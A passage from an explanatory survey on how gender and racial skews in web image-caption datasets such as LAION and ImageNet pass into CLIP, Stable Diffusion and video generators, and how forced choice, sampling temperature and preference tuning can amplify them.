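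The invented archive of 1,000 film scenes, now treated as 1,000 photographs, illustrates what this means for groups of people. Each caption contains the word "rescued" if the photograph shows a rescue, and all photographs of the same group count as interchangeable.

| Pair | Share expected by chance | Actual share | Ratio | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A and "rescued" | 0.80 × 0.54 = 43.2% | 48% | 1.11 | 0.11 |
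| Group B and "rescued" | 0.20 × 0.54 = 10.8% | 6% | 0.56 | −0.59 |

The logarithms differ by 0.69, the logarithm of 2, because A's rescue rate is twice B's. Group size doesn't affect this gap, which would still be 0.69 if an editor cut group A to 200 photographs and kept its rescue rate. So in the ideal case, contrastive learning passes on portrayal skew but not frequency skew. With τ at 0.01, the gap corresponds to a difference of only 0.007 in cosine similarity.

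An image generator such as Stable Diffusion (2022) learns to produce pictures that fit a text, and it inherits a different mixture of skews. If a perfect generator learned from this archive and a user asked for a picture of a rescue, it would show someone from group A 89% of the time, as often as A appears in the archive's rescues. Its output would therefore combine both skews.

Real models only approximate the formula. A pair that never occurs would need a score of minus infinity, but cosine similarity can't go below −1. *A Probabilistic Model Behind Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) uses this mismatch to argue that models don't need to learn pointwise mutual information, and adds that closer estimates of the underlying quantity don't seem to improve embeddings. Most photographs are also unique, so a model has to score each one by its resemblance to others.

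Still, the formula seems to be a good guide to which concepts CLIP recognizes easily. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) measured how much more often than chance pairs of words appear together in the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million image-caption pairs. It then tested CLIP models trained on that collection with artificial pictures of the same concept pairs. Accuracy correlated strongly with the co-occurrence measure (r = 0.97), with a 14% accuracy gap between pictures in the top and bottom 5% on that measure. The experiment tested recognition, not associations with social groups.

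### ImageNet's person categories

Earlier image collections used fixed categories instead of captions. The best known is ImageNet, which a research team built in 2009. Yang, Qinami and colleagues explain in *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019) that the team took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words, and downloaded candidate pictures from search engines. More than 50,000 online workers then checked whether the pictures fitted their categories. The finished collection had 14 million images in about 22,000 categories, 2,832 of which described people.

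This procedure could skew how people were portrayed even if nobody involved held a stereotype. The pictures for "Bahamian" mostly showed people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions. Yang and colleagues trace this to both stages of collection, because search engines returned the most distinctive pictures and the workers could agree only on those.

Many of the categories were unsuitable as image labels. Yang and colleagues judged 1,593 of them unsafe. According to The Art Newspaper (2019), 438 were offensive in any context and 1,155 in some contexts. Only 158 of the remaining 1,239 described something visible; a photograph cannot show that somebody is a philanthropist, for example. The findings came out while ImageNet Roulette, an art project by Trevor Paglen and Kate Crawford, was drawing public attention to the same labels.

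ImageNet (2021) later announced that it had removed 2,702 person categories from the full collection, which would leave 130. The change did not affect the 1,000 categories that most researchers use, only three of which describe people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player).

Removing a label doesn't change who appears in the other pictures. Girrbach and colleagues cite a 2019 count by Dulhanty and Wong, who used software to estimate the gender and age of the faces in ImageNet. In the 1,000-category set, the software classified about 42% of the faces as female and only 1.7% as over 60. In the person categories, it classified 31% as female.

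### Larger collections were not less biased

CLIP's developers replaced fixed categories with whatever text accompanied a picture on the web. OpenAI did not release its 400 million image-text pairs, so the organisation LAION published LAION-400M in 2021 as an open substitute. Its text is mostly alt text, the description a web page supplies in case a picture doesn't load. LAION used an existing CLIP model to discard pairs whose picture and text didn't seem to match. The older model's associations therefore influenced which pictures later models would learn from.

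The first audit, *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane 2021), found pornography, depictions of rape, ethnic slurs and "malign stereotypes" in the collection. Some developers hoped that a larger collection would dilute such material. Researchers could test this hope soon afterward, when LAION released LAION-5B, a much larger collection whose English part has 2.3 billion pairs.

In *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) ran software that detects hateful, targeted or aggressive language on 3.2 million captions from the smaller collection and 12.8 million from the larger one. The share classed as hateful rose from 0.298% to 0.344%, or about one more caption in every 2,000. The relative increase was at least 12% even when they compared the high end of the estimate for the smaller collection with the low end for the larger one. They suggest that LAION may have drawn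 on lower-quality parts of the web for the larger collection, and note that it also relaxed its CLIP filter.

They then compared two CLIP models of the same design, one trained on each collection. They tested both on standardised portraits of 597 people who had stated their own race and gender. Each model had to assign every portrait one of eight labels: human being, animal, gorilla, chimpanzee, orangutan, thief, criminal or suspicious person.

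| Result | LAION-400M | LAION-2B-en |
|---|---|---|
| All portraits labelled "human being" | 18.6% | 9.4% |
| Black women labelled "criminal" | 21.2% | 41.3% |
| Black men labelled "criminal" | 14.0% | 77.4% |
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 73.9% | 75.4% |

The model trained on the larger collection was slightly better at recognising objects and far more likely to label a Black man a criminal. These percentages depend heavily on the choice of labels. The options included "human being", which few people use to caption a portrait, but not ordinary words such as "man" or "woman". The model also picks whichever label has the highest similarity, even by a small margin, so a modest change in association could produce a very large change in the percentages.

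The result also varied with the model. Girrbach and colleagues summarise a 2024 study in which Birhane and another group of colleagues tested 14 models. For some large models, more data raised the probability of the label "criminal" by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men. For some smaller models, it lowered that probability. With larger collections, models also misclassified people as animals less often.

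Other comparisons suggest that the choice of data matters more than the amount. Al Sahili and colleagues (2025) found that moving from LAION-400M to the larger collection doubled the gender skew of CLIP models. When they compared models trained on LAION's and OpenAI's collections, each with 400 million pairs, the LAION model had more gender bias and OpenAI's had more racial bias. *Neutral-Reference Prompting for Vision-Language Models* (2026) sums up this research as evidence against the idea that bigger is generally fairer.

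Filtering for quality may not help either. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and Wilson, 2025), the largest comparison of CLIP models up to that time, found that models trained on collections filtered to improve performance tended to be more biased. Models that performed better were also often more biased, with correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Larger collections can also differ from smaller ones in how much they repeat. *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023) cites a finding that nearly 30% of the pairs in LAION-2B-en are duplicates, and each copy counts again toward the co-occurrences that a model learns.

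### Gender and age in online pictures

A writer can mention a doctor without giving a gender, but a photograph of a doctor nearly always suggests one. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) tested whether this makes pictures more skewed than text. They took 3,495 words for kinds of people, such as "nurse", "banker" and "neighbour", from WordNet and downloaded the top 100 Google Images results for each in August 2020. Three people labelled the gender of each face. To measure the skew in text, they used word embeddings trained on Google News.

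Both measures run from −1 (entirely female) to 1 (entirely male). Across the 2,986 words for which Guilbeault and colleagues had both, the average was 0.14 in pictures, or about 57% male faces, and 0.03 in text. The text scores are harder to interpret because the researchers stretched them so that the most male and most female words sat at the two ends of the scale. They report that other ways of scaling gave the same result.

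Pictures showed 685 occupations as more male than they are in US labour statistics, while text showed them as less male. The average gender score was 0.08 in the official figures (about 54% male), 0.15 in pictures (about 57.5% male) and zero in text. Pictures were closer than text to what 2,500 people said they believed about each word, overstating the public's male associations by 0.025, while text understated them by 0.084. An image model may therefore learn roughly the stereotype that people already hold, in a slightly stronger form.

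In an accompanying experiment, 423 Americans searched Google for either pictures or written descriptions of occupations. Those who searched for pictures showed stronger gender associations afterward.

Age is a useful test of whether such patterns merely reflect reality, because US census data show no systematic age difference between working men and women. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) covers nearly 1.4 million pictures and videos and reports that women were shown as younger in every source. On the film site IMDb, where the true ages of the people pictured are known, women were on average 6.5 years younger than men. The gap was 3.3 years for the same kind of pictures on Wikipedia and 5.1 years in UTK, a collection made for training face-analysis software.

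In census figures for sales, production and service work, women were the older group in every year examined, yet Google Images showed them as younger. The gap was slightly wider for better-paid and more prestigious occupations, with correlations of about 0.1. Lauzen's film counts show the same pattern, with far fewer women than men over 40.

The skew also appears in text. In GPT-2 Large, a text-only model from 2019, words more strongly associated with men also tended to be associated with older age (r = 0.87). Nature Asia reports that when ChatGPT wrote about 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations, it made the women 1.6 years younger than the men on average.

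### Who appears in LAION-400M

Girrbach and colleagues set out to label everyone visible in a complete training collection, LAION-400M, whereas the studies above sampled the web or tested finished models. Some of the collection's links no longer worked by September 2022, but the researchers recovered 376 million image-text pairs, about 91% of the total. Software found 277 million people in the pictures. The researchers dropped those who appeared too small to judge, which left 200 million people in 108 million pictures.

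Girrbach and colleagues had three AI models label gender and race in a sample, then used the cases where the models agreed to train a faster classifier for the rest. The labels record perceived gender and race, judged from appearance alone, and the race labels are much less certain than the gender labels.

The classifier labelled 42% of the people as men and 35% as women. The rest were of unclear gender or shared a frame with someone of another gender. White people were the largest racial group at about 28%, four times the share of Black people, the next largest group. The classifier found no clear sign of race for more than half of the people, so White people made up over half of those whose race it labelled.

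Girrbach and colleagues say CLIP treats men as the default gender because the data contain more men. That is less obvious given how contrastive learning works, because in the ideal case a group's size drops out of the formula. The surplus could still matter in practice, since it gives a model more examples of men to learn from. A more direct explanation would be that captions mention gender less often for men, but counting the people pictured can't show whether they do.

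The collection also covers the world unevenly. About 603,000 pictures that show people have captions naming the United States, and about 602,000 have captions naming India, although India has roughly four times the population. China appears in more captions than any other country, but fewer than a quarter of those pictures show a person. Countries in Africa, South America and Southeast Asia have few pictures relative to their populations.

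Two checks suggest that this makeup is typical of web collections. Girrbach and colleagues applied their classifiers to CC12M, a separate collection of 12 million pairs, and found similar proportions, with an even larger share of White people. In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) analysed 79,902 faces from the cleaned version of LAION-5B, which LAION released in 2024 after withdrawing the original in 2023. One classifier labelled 57 to 61% of the faces as men, and another labelled more than 70% as men. Both labelled 50 to 60% as White. The collection's multilingual part was slightly more racially diverse than the English part but had a larger surplus of men.

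Women were overrepresented among the younger faces and men among the older ones, as in Guilbeault and colleagues' data. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues also found a link between men and angry expressions, which scored 0.42 on a scale from 0 (no link) to 1 (the strongest possible link). If 59% of the faces are men's, that score implies that about 76% of the angry faces are too. Women were overrepresented among happy faces, but less strongly (0.19).

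### Which words appear beside whom

Girrbach and colleagues collected every picture whose alt text contained one of 63 crime-related terms. They compared each group's share of those pictures with its usual share of the collection, leaving out pictures where the gender or race was mixed or unclear.

| Group | Change in share beside crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
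| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

These percentages are relative to each group's share of all pictures. A group with 2% of all pictures and 6% of those with crime words would have an increase of 200%. Middle Eastern people's small share of all pictures roughly triples among those with crime words, while the fall for White people involves many more pictures. Because the measure removes group size, it is close to what CLIP learns in the ideal case. An increase of 206% means a ratio of 3.06 in the contrastive formula, or a logarithm of 1.12.

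The counts don't show that captions call these people criminals, because the list includes "arrest", "suspect", "prosecution" and "corruption", which also appear in captions about police officers, lawyers and politicians. It also includes "battery", which in alt text must often mean the electrical kind. Some of the Middle Eastern figure may come from news coverage of terrorism and war, since the list also contains "terrorist".

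A model can't easily separate these cases, because alt text describes a whole picture and CLIP compares it with a single embedding of that picture. Suppose a photograph shows a policeman alone outside a bank, with the caption "Robbery suspect still at large". Training associates "robbery" and "suspect" with a picture of a man, although he is not the suspect, because nothing in the pair marks which words refer to him. If many pictures with the word "robbery" show men, whatever their part in the events, the model comes to associate the word with men.

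A photograph of a fireman carrying a woman might have the caption "Dramatic flood rescue", which doesn't identify the rescuer. A model can learn from such image-caption pairs who tends to appear in rescue scenes, but it would need more detailed captions to learn who saves whom. Only 17% of the pictures with people in LAION-400M show both men and women. In the others, a word usually becomes linked to one gender, which gives a model many examples for learning different associations for men and women.

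Captions also differ in tone. Excluding neutral captions, 33% of those beside men were negative, compared with 21% beside women. But software trained to detect hate speech gave higher scores to captions beside women, and Girrbach and colleagues found that much of the highest-scoring material was pornographic. Among racial groups, Middle Eastern people had the highest share of negative captions, at 40%, again excluding neutral ones.

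Girrbach and colleagues also looked for themes in new captions that an AI model wrote for each person. The topics most closely tied to Middle Eastern men included weapons and the military. Those for Black women included poverty and hunger, and for White women, pregnancy and flowers. Some of these links may come from the model that wrote the captions, although they found that it rarely used crime words and was positive overall.

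### Testing how much passes into models

With the whole collection labelled, Girrbach and colleagues could compare the gender balance beside a word with a model's association for the same word.

1. **Choosing words.** They combined Guilbeault and colleagues' list of kinds of people with So-B-IT, a list of words made for finding bias in image-text models. Words that appeared fewer than 100 times in LAION-400M were dropped, which left 2,261 from the first list and 356 from the second.
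2. **Scoring the data.** For each word, they found all the captions that contained it and kept those whose pictures showed only women or only men. The score was the share that showed women. If 400 such pictures went with "plumber" and 40 showed women, the score would be 0.10.
3. **Scoring CLIP.** They measured how close the word's embedding lay to pictures of women and to pictures of men, and expressed the difference as an effect size. They repeated this with three sets of test pictures.
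4. **Scoring Stable Diffusion.** Two versions of the generator produced pictures from the prompt "A picture of a" followed by the word. Girrbach and colleagues kept up to 100 per word that showed one person of clear gender, and the score was the share of women.
5. **Comparing the scores.** They plotted each word's data score against its model score and fitted a straight line.

The result is usually given as R², the fraction of the variation in model scores that the line accounts for. With the first word list, R² was between 0.57 and 0.71 for CLIP, and highest when the test pictures came from LAION-400M. It was 0.64 and 0.63 for the two versions of Stable Diffusion. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models. The link was weaker for the So-B-IT words, probably because many of them are adjectives that often describe things other than people.

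This is the basis for the claim that co-occurrence predicts 60 to 70% of the gender bias in these models. The percentage is an R² value, which describes how words differ from one another, not the total amount of bias. R² would stay the same if a model shifted every word toward men by the same amount, or if it doubled every difference in the data.

Both CLIP and Stable Diffusion show signs of such a shift toward men. Words that appeared about equally often with women and men tended to lean male in CLIP, whereas the ideal formula would put them near neutral, or slightly toward women if women appeared in fewer pictures overall. Stable Diffusion produced mostly men for many words that appeared mostly with women in the data. The data counts therefore predict the order of words from most female to most male better than they predict each word's actual lean.

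The line also works best across a wide range of words. When Girrbach and colleagues looked only at 59 crime words, all except "felony" leaned male in both the data and CLIP. But within that group, the correlation between how male a word's pictures were and how strongly CLIP linked the word to men was positive but low.

### What the test leaves open about cause

The CLIP models in the test learned from LAION-400M, so most of their associations very likely came from that dataset. The test can't establish that each association came from the direct pairing of a word with pictures of women or men. The models might associate "nurse" with women because of the pictures captioned with that word, or because it shares captions with "midwife" and "ward", which also have female associations. Girrbach and colleagues call the second route indirect co-occurrence and didn't include it in their predictions.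 If it matters, balancing the numbers of women and men pictured with "nurse" would remove only part of the association.

A good prediction isn't enough to show that a model learned its patterns from the collection that was counted. The Stable Diffusion models were trained on parts of LAION-5B, not LAION-400M, yet counts from LAION-400M predicted their output about as well as they predicted CLIP's. The two collections probably have similar patterns because both come from the web. Counts from any other large web collection might predict a model's output nearly as well, even if the model wasn't trained on it.

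Girrbach and colleagues trained no new models, so they could not test cause directly. That would require changing the pairings in a collection, training a model on it from scratch and checking whether the model's associations moved by the predicted amount. Using curves instead of straight lines improved the fit by only one to three points, which suggests that the unexplained 30 to 40% has more to do with indirect links, measurement error or the training process than with the shape of the line.

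A newer experiment on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, supports the idea that the associations come from early training on images. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) found that changing a single colour in a picture could shift a model's internal gender association about as much as changing the category of occupation. The paper suggests that the models learned to link pink with women because the two often appear together in photographs. The associations were present before the later training that turns such a model into an assistant. They also differed from what the language part produced from words alone, which suggests that the part that processes images is a source.

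Girrbach and colleagues describe their results on race as inconclusive because too few words appeared often enough with people who weren't White. Suppose a word appears with 1,000 pictures of people, of whom 45% are women and 2% belong to a small racial group. By chance alone, the estimate for women would typically be off by about 1.6 percentage points, which is small relative to 45%. The estimate for the racial group, based on only 20 pictures, would typically be off by about 0.4 points, more than a fifth of its value. Many words are much rarer, and a few White people mislabeled as members of the group could outnumber its actual members.

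The crime-word counts avoid some of this problem because they pool 63 words. They are good evidence that the data is skewed by race, but they can't show whether a model's racial associations match the data word by word. Tests of trained models also find a racial skew. Girrbach and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Berg and colleagues in which CLIP put Black people's faces into crime-related categories disproportionately often. But OpenAI hasn't released the collection it trained CLIP on, so nobody outside the company can compare the model's errors with its training images and captions.

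## How training and generation enlarge a skew

Bias amplification occurs when a model's output is more skewed than its training data. The simplest case is a system that has to name one person and always picks the more likely one. Preference tuning can also enlarge a skew, though in some experiments it sharply reduced one. Measuring amplification requires care, because much of the amplification researchers first saw in one image generator came from comparing its output with the wrong training pictures.

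### Choosing the likelier person every time

In the invented archive of 1,000 film scenes, 60% of people from group A are rescued, compared with 30% from group B. Suppose a model trained on it has to finish a story in which one person from each group is in the water and only one survives. If the model keeps this two-to-one ratio, it gives A a 67% probability of surviving and B 33%. A program that always picks the more likely option will then save A in every story, while one that samples in proportion to these probabilities will save A in about 67 stories out of 100.

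A developer who cares only about accuracy will prefer the program that always names A. If A survives in two-thirds of such stories, that program is right 67% of the time. A program that samples A and B in those proportions is right only when its random draw matches the story, which happens (2/3)² + (1/3)², or 56%, of the time. The more accurate program is also more skewed, since nobody from B ever survives in its stories.

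Chatbots often work somewhere between these extremes. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how strongly the software favours likely words. The software raises each word's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, A's probability stays at 67%. It rises to 80% at 0.5 and 94% at 0.25, and approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. Two products built on the same model could therefore differ greatly in how often they name someone from B. The effect is largest when the story contains little other information about whom to name.

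### A measure of bias amplification

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, introduced an early measure of bias amplification. For each activity, such as cooking, they calculated a bias score toward men:

b = pictures of men cooking ÷ (pictures of men cooking + pictures of women cooking).

If an activity's score toward men is b, its score toward women is 1 − b. Each activity has one pair of scores for the training pictures and another for a model's answers about new pictures. For each activity, the change is the answer score minus the training score for the gender that was in the majority in training. The mean bias amplification is the average of these changes, so it is positive if the majorities grow on average.

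Men made up 33% of the people cooking in the training pictures but only 16% in the model's answers, so women's share rose from 67% to 84%, an increase of 17 percentage points. The skew grew by much less on average, by 5.0 points across 212 activities and by 3.6 points in a second test on 66 kinds of object. The average was higher, at 7.2 points, for activities in which one gender made up more than 70% of the people in the training pictures. The skew grew in 46% of the activities and stayed the same or shrank in the rest.

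Forced choice could explain a result like the one for cooking. If a model recognised the cook's gender in half of the pictures and labelled the cook a woman in the rest, it would label 16.5% of the cooks as men, almost the figure that Zhao and colleagues observed. They didn't test this explanation, but they note that a classifier trained only for accuracy on unbalanced labels learns to predict the majority label every time. Their model also had to guess often, since it got both the activity and a role in it right only about 24% of the time. Current models recognise pictures far better, so they should have to guess less often.

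### Prompts that don't match the captions

The 2017 measure assumes that the new pictures resemble the training pictures. This is often false for image generators, because people who test them write prompts quite different from the training captions.

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, showed how much this matters for Stable Diffusion. They chose 62 occupations and generated 500 pictures for each one with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". For comparison, they drew 500 training pictures per occupation whose captions contained the word. Software estimated the gender of each face. If G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T is the percentage in the training pictures, then

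amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|.

Women appeared in 25% of the training pictures of engineers and 10% of the generated ones. Their share was 25 percentage points from an even split in the training pictures and 40 points from it in the generated ones, so the amplification was 15 points. The average amplification across all the occupations and prompts was 12.6 points.

This comparison is flawed because 59.5% of the captions mentioned gender and none of the prompts did. Caption writers also mention gender more often when it is unusual for the job. They did so for 68% of the female mechanics and 30% of the male ones. Women in male-dominated jobs are therefore overrepresented in pictures with gendered captions. For engineers, women appeared in 40% of the pictures whose captions mentioned gender and 10% of those whose captions didn't. The model's pictures of engineers also showed women 10%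 of the time, so there was no amplification relative to the pictures whose captions, like the prompts, didn't mention gender.

Seshadri and colleagues repeated the calculation for every occupation with training captions that were progressively more like the prompts.

| Training captions compared | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All that name the occupation | 12.6 points | 12.1 points |
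| Those without gender words | 8.7 | 8.0 |
| Those worded most like the prompt | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Worded like the prompt, without gender words | 4.4 | 3.6 |

About two-thirds of the apparent amplification disappeared. Amplification was minimal when the researchers used training captions as prompts. But the wording of the prompt still made a difference. After both corrections, version 1.4 amplified the skew by 1.1 points for "a photo of the face of" and 8.7 points for "a portrait photo of".

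This finding changes the explanation for the skew more than its consequences. Someone who asks for an engineer without mentioning gender still gets about nine men for every woman, even though a quarter of the engineers in the training pictures are women. The average also leaves out occupations whose majority gender changed between the training data and the output, and Girrbach and colleagues found many such reversals in Stable Diffusion.

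### How preference tuning can magnify a small difference

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, describe the usual process of preference tuning for language models, and developers of image and video generators use similar methods. People compare two outputs for the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model learns from these choices to give any output a single score, s. It usually treats the chance that people prefer output 1 to output 2 as

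1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(s₁ − s₂))).

A score difference of 1 means a predicted 73% chance that people will choose the higher-scoring output, and a difference of 2 means an 88% chance. The software then adjusts the original model to produce higher-scoring outputs. Some newer methods use people's choices to adjust the original model directly, without a separate reward model.

Developers commonly add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The ideal result of that trade-off has a simple form:

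new probability = old probability × exp(score ÷ β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a video model shows a man in 60% of its videos of someone driving, and the reward model scores videos of men just 0.1 higher. Tuning raises the share of men to 80% when β is 0.1 and to 92% when β is 0.05. As β approaches zero, the share approaches 100%. If the scores are equal, the share stays at 60%.

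Preference tuning can turn a slight, perhaps unnoticed preference into a large change in who appears. It can also reduce a skew in the original model, because the preference could run in either direction.

### Forty-two actions in four video models

Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, tested this in video generators. They wrote prompts for 42 actions, including baking, driving, crying, lifting and reading, each with a fixed setting, such as a person baking cookies in a cosy kitchen. Each prompt had one version that said only "a person" and seven that named an ethnic group, such as "an East Asian person". None mentioned gender. Each model made ten videos per prompt.

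Three vision-language models then classified the gender and ethnicity of the person in 16 frames of each video, and a majority vote decided the label. In a check on 400 videos, these labels correlated with human judgements at 0.89 for gender and 0.73 for ethnicity, so the gender results are more dependable.

The gender score is

(videos showing men − videos showing women) ÷ (videos showing men + videos showing women).

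The score runs from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men), with 0 for equal numbers. A score of 0.5 means three men for every woman. Cai and colleagues use zero as a reference point but don't claim that men and women do every activity equally often.

The four models form two pairs, each with an original model and a version that other developers tuned on human preferences. The scores below are averages over the prompts that named an ethnic group.

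| Model | Gender score | Share of men |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | 0.48 | 74% |
| InstructVideo (ModelScope after tuning) | 0.53 | 76% |
| VideoCrafter-2 | 0.76 | 88% |
| T2V-Turbo-V1 (VideoCrafter-2 after tuning) | 0.83 | 92% |

The male skew rose after tuning in both pairs. The rise for ModelScope could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11), but the rise for VideoCrafter-2 is much less likely to be (p = 0.009). The change was clearest in videos of Black people, where men's share rose from 70% to 76% in the ModelScope pair and from 81% to 90% in the VideoCrafter-2 pair. Both increases were statistically significant.

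Most of the skew was there before tuning, and it didn't come from the actions in the video training data. Cai and colleagues examined WebVid-10M, a collection of captioned videos used to train the original models, and found slightly more women than men performing the same 42 actions (a score of −0.11). They suspect the models inherited a male default from the image generators they were built on. The mismatch that Seshadri and colleagues found could also contribute if video captions, like picture captions, mention gender more often for some people than others.

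The results for race are mixed. Given only the prompt "a person", all four models generated mostly White people. The score for White overrepresentation barely changed between ModelScope and InstructVideo (0.77 to 0.78) and fell between VideoCrafter-2 and T2V-Turbo-V1 (0.69 to 0.64), an apparent improvement. The probability that two videos would show people from different racial groups also fell slightly in both pairs, but these drops could be due to chance.

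The apparent improvement in T2V-Turbo-V1 probably comes from how the score is calculated. The score is a group's share of the videos minus an equal share, which Cai and colleagues define as one-seventh because there are seven groups. Under that definition, no group could score below −0.14, but some published scores are as low as −0.25. Those scores are possible only if an equal share means one divided by the number of groups that appeared. On that reading, White people made up about 89% of the people shown by both VideoCrafter-2 and T2V-Turbo-V1. The equal share rose because Black people, who were in about 1% of VideoCrafter-2's videos, did not appear in T2V-Turbo-V1's. The same calculation gives 97% White people for ModelScope, not the 91% stated in the paper, and 98% for InstructVideo.

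### From raters' choices to finished videos

Comparing finished models can't show which part of the tuning caused a change, so Cai and colleagues also examined the earlier stages. They started with HPDv2 and Pick-a-Pic, two collections of human choices between generated pictures.

Pictures of White people made up the largest share of the raters' choices in both collections, at 43% in HPDv2 and 40% in Pick-a-Pic. Cai and colleagues take this as a strong preference for White people, but they don't report how often each group appeared in the pictures that raters chose from. If White people appeared in half of those pictures, a 43% share would mean that raters picked them less often than chance. The reward models didn't learn a clear preference for White people. HPSv2.0, which its developers built from CLIP and trained on HPDv2, favoured them less than CLIP did.

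The evidence on gender is better, because it comes from raters choosing directly between a picture of a man and a picture of a woman. Raters in HPDv2 favoured men for 18 of 26 actions, and raters in Pick-a-Pic favoured women for 11 of 18. Both patterns are fairly weak. If raters had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 would occur about 8% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 11 to 7 almost half the time.

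HPSv2.0, the reward model trained on HPDv2, had a much stronger lean. The researchers generated pictures of men and women doing the same things and had each reward model score them against a prompt that didn't mention gender. On average, HPSv2.0 scored the pictures of men 0.60 standard deviations higher. PickScore, which was trained on Pick-a-Pic, scored the pictures of women 0.12 higher. HPSv2.1 scored them 0.10 higher, but its developers haven't released its training data. CLIP had already scored the pictures of women 0.07 higher, and the averages for PickScore and HPSv2.1 weren't significantly different from that.

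Cai and colleagues then tuned a separate copy of one video model, a faster version of VideoCrafter-2, with each reward model. They also built two reward models, one to favour men and one to favour women. Positive numbers in the second column mean the reward model favours men.

| Reward model used for tuning | Lean of the reward model | Gender score of the videos | Share of men |
|---|---|---|---|
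| None | – | 0.80 | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 0.23 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 0.37 | 69% |
| Built to favour men | 1.53 | 0.96 | 98% |
| Built to favour women | −0.74 | 0.31 | 65% |

This is the study's strongest evidence that preference tuning changes who appears, because all five tuned versions started from the same model. The videos always shifted in the direction the reward model leaned, but the size of the shift didn't match the strength of the lean. HPSv2.1 leaned only slightly toward women but shifted the videos further than the reward model built to favour them. A small preference can evidently have a large effect, and testing the reward model alone wouldn't have predicted how large.

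T2V-Turbo-V1 had a higher male skew than VideoCrafter-2, even though its developers also tuned it with HPSv2.1, which reduced the male skew when used on its own. They used two other models for feedback at the same time, and these may have increased the skew.

Tuning also made the perceived gender and ethnicity of people in the videos more consistent from frame to frame. Perceived gender stayed the same throughout 88.5% of videos before tuning, compared with 98.3% after tuning with HPSv2.0 and about 94% with HPSv2.1 or PickScore. For perceived ethnicity, the share rose from 57% to between 70% and 83%. Cai and colleagues worry that smoother videos make a stereotype look more natural and harder to notice. But consistency also rose in the versions that showed more women, so the increase doesn't depend on a stereotype getting stronger.

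### Reward data designed to reverse the skew

Cai and colleagues built two reward models to test whether developers can control the effect. They paired every picture of a man with every picture of a woman from the same ethnic group doing the same thing. With 42 actions, seven groups and 100 pictures of each gender for every combination of action and group, this gave 2.94 million pairs. In one dataset, the woman's picture was always marked as preferred, and in the other, the man's was. They also added about 538,000 pairs from HPDv2 in which the pictures had no faces.

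Tuning with the reward model that favoured women reduced the share of men from 90% to 65%. The share fell for every ethnic group, but more for East Asian people (from 86% to 55%) than for Black people (from 89% to 70%). The actions most sensitive to tuning in either direction were sleeping, stretching and reading, which most people wouldn't think of as strongly male or female.

Cai and colleagues chose not to build a neutral reward model, arguing that it would reinforce the skew already in the video model. In the simple formula for preference tuning, however, equal scores would leave the skew unchanged. They suggest that developers could find a mixture of the two datasets that brings the output closer to balance, but they tested only the two extremes, one of which left women in just 2% of the videos. They also acknowledge that somebody could use the same method to exclude a group deliberately.

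The 42 actions don't include rescuing anyone or being rescued. But the experiment shows that reward data can change who appears in a video, and a developer could probably use the same method to change who gets rescued.

### What a reward model's score for a group's name means

Text reward models are easier to question directly. Christian and colleagues asked ten publicly available ones, "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?" and had each score more than 7,300 possible answers. They then compared the models' rankings with a human ranking from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose between pairs of things taken from Wikipedia. The human ranking drew on 1.8 million choices by 12,515 people.

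"Black people" ranked about 203rd with the human raters but 6,591st on average across the ten reward models. This is one of the largest gaps Christian and colleagues report, and it's worrying because developers use models like these to train chatbots.

The result may reflect how the reward models score mentions of the group more than how they value its members. The models also ranked "Human sexual activity" far lower than human raters did, at 5,913th on average compared with 45th. Christian and colleagues suggest that both results could be side effects of training models to be harmless. If raters often reject abusive examples that name certain groups, a reward model could learn to mark down any answer that names those groups.

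Another test by Christian and colleagues supports this. They searched for the short strings of text that one reward model scored lowest as answers to questions about "the greatest thing ever" and "the worst thing ever". Both sets of results included strings with the word "Jews" alongside fragments of computer code. If the model rated the group negatively, it should have given the word a high score as an answer to the question about the worst thing. A low score on both questions is consistent with a model that penalizes the word itself. The researchers call this "linguistic erasure", and it could still do harm if a chatbot learned to leave some groups out of its answers.

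A score for a single phrase is weak evidence about how a model would treat people. "Black people" is an odd answer to the question, and reward models normally score whole replies in context. The website's visitors aren't a representative sample of the public, and they also saw pictures. The models' rankings are strange in other ways too; one model put "Sports bra" first. To find out whether a reward model prefers one group to another, a researcher would have to compare its scores for answers that are identical except for the group they name.

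Christian and colleagues also found that most of the reward models gave higher scores to words that are more common in English. When the researchers allowed for how positive each word was, the link remained in two to eight of the ten models, depending on the question. A reward model should score answers on their quality, however common their words are. If this link also holds for longer answers, tuning could produce a frequency skew, favouring people and groups simply because the original training text mentions them more often.

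### Models that learn from one another's pictures

One model's output often becomes another's input. Generated pictures end up on the web, where developers may collect them for training. Some products also pass pictures and descriptions back and forth between models. In an early example, LAION used an older CLIP model to choose training pairs.

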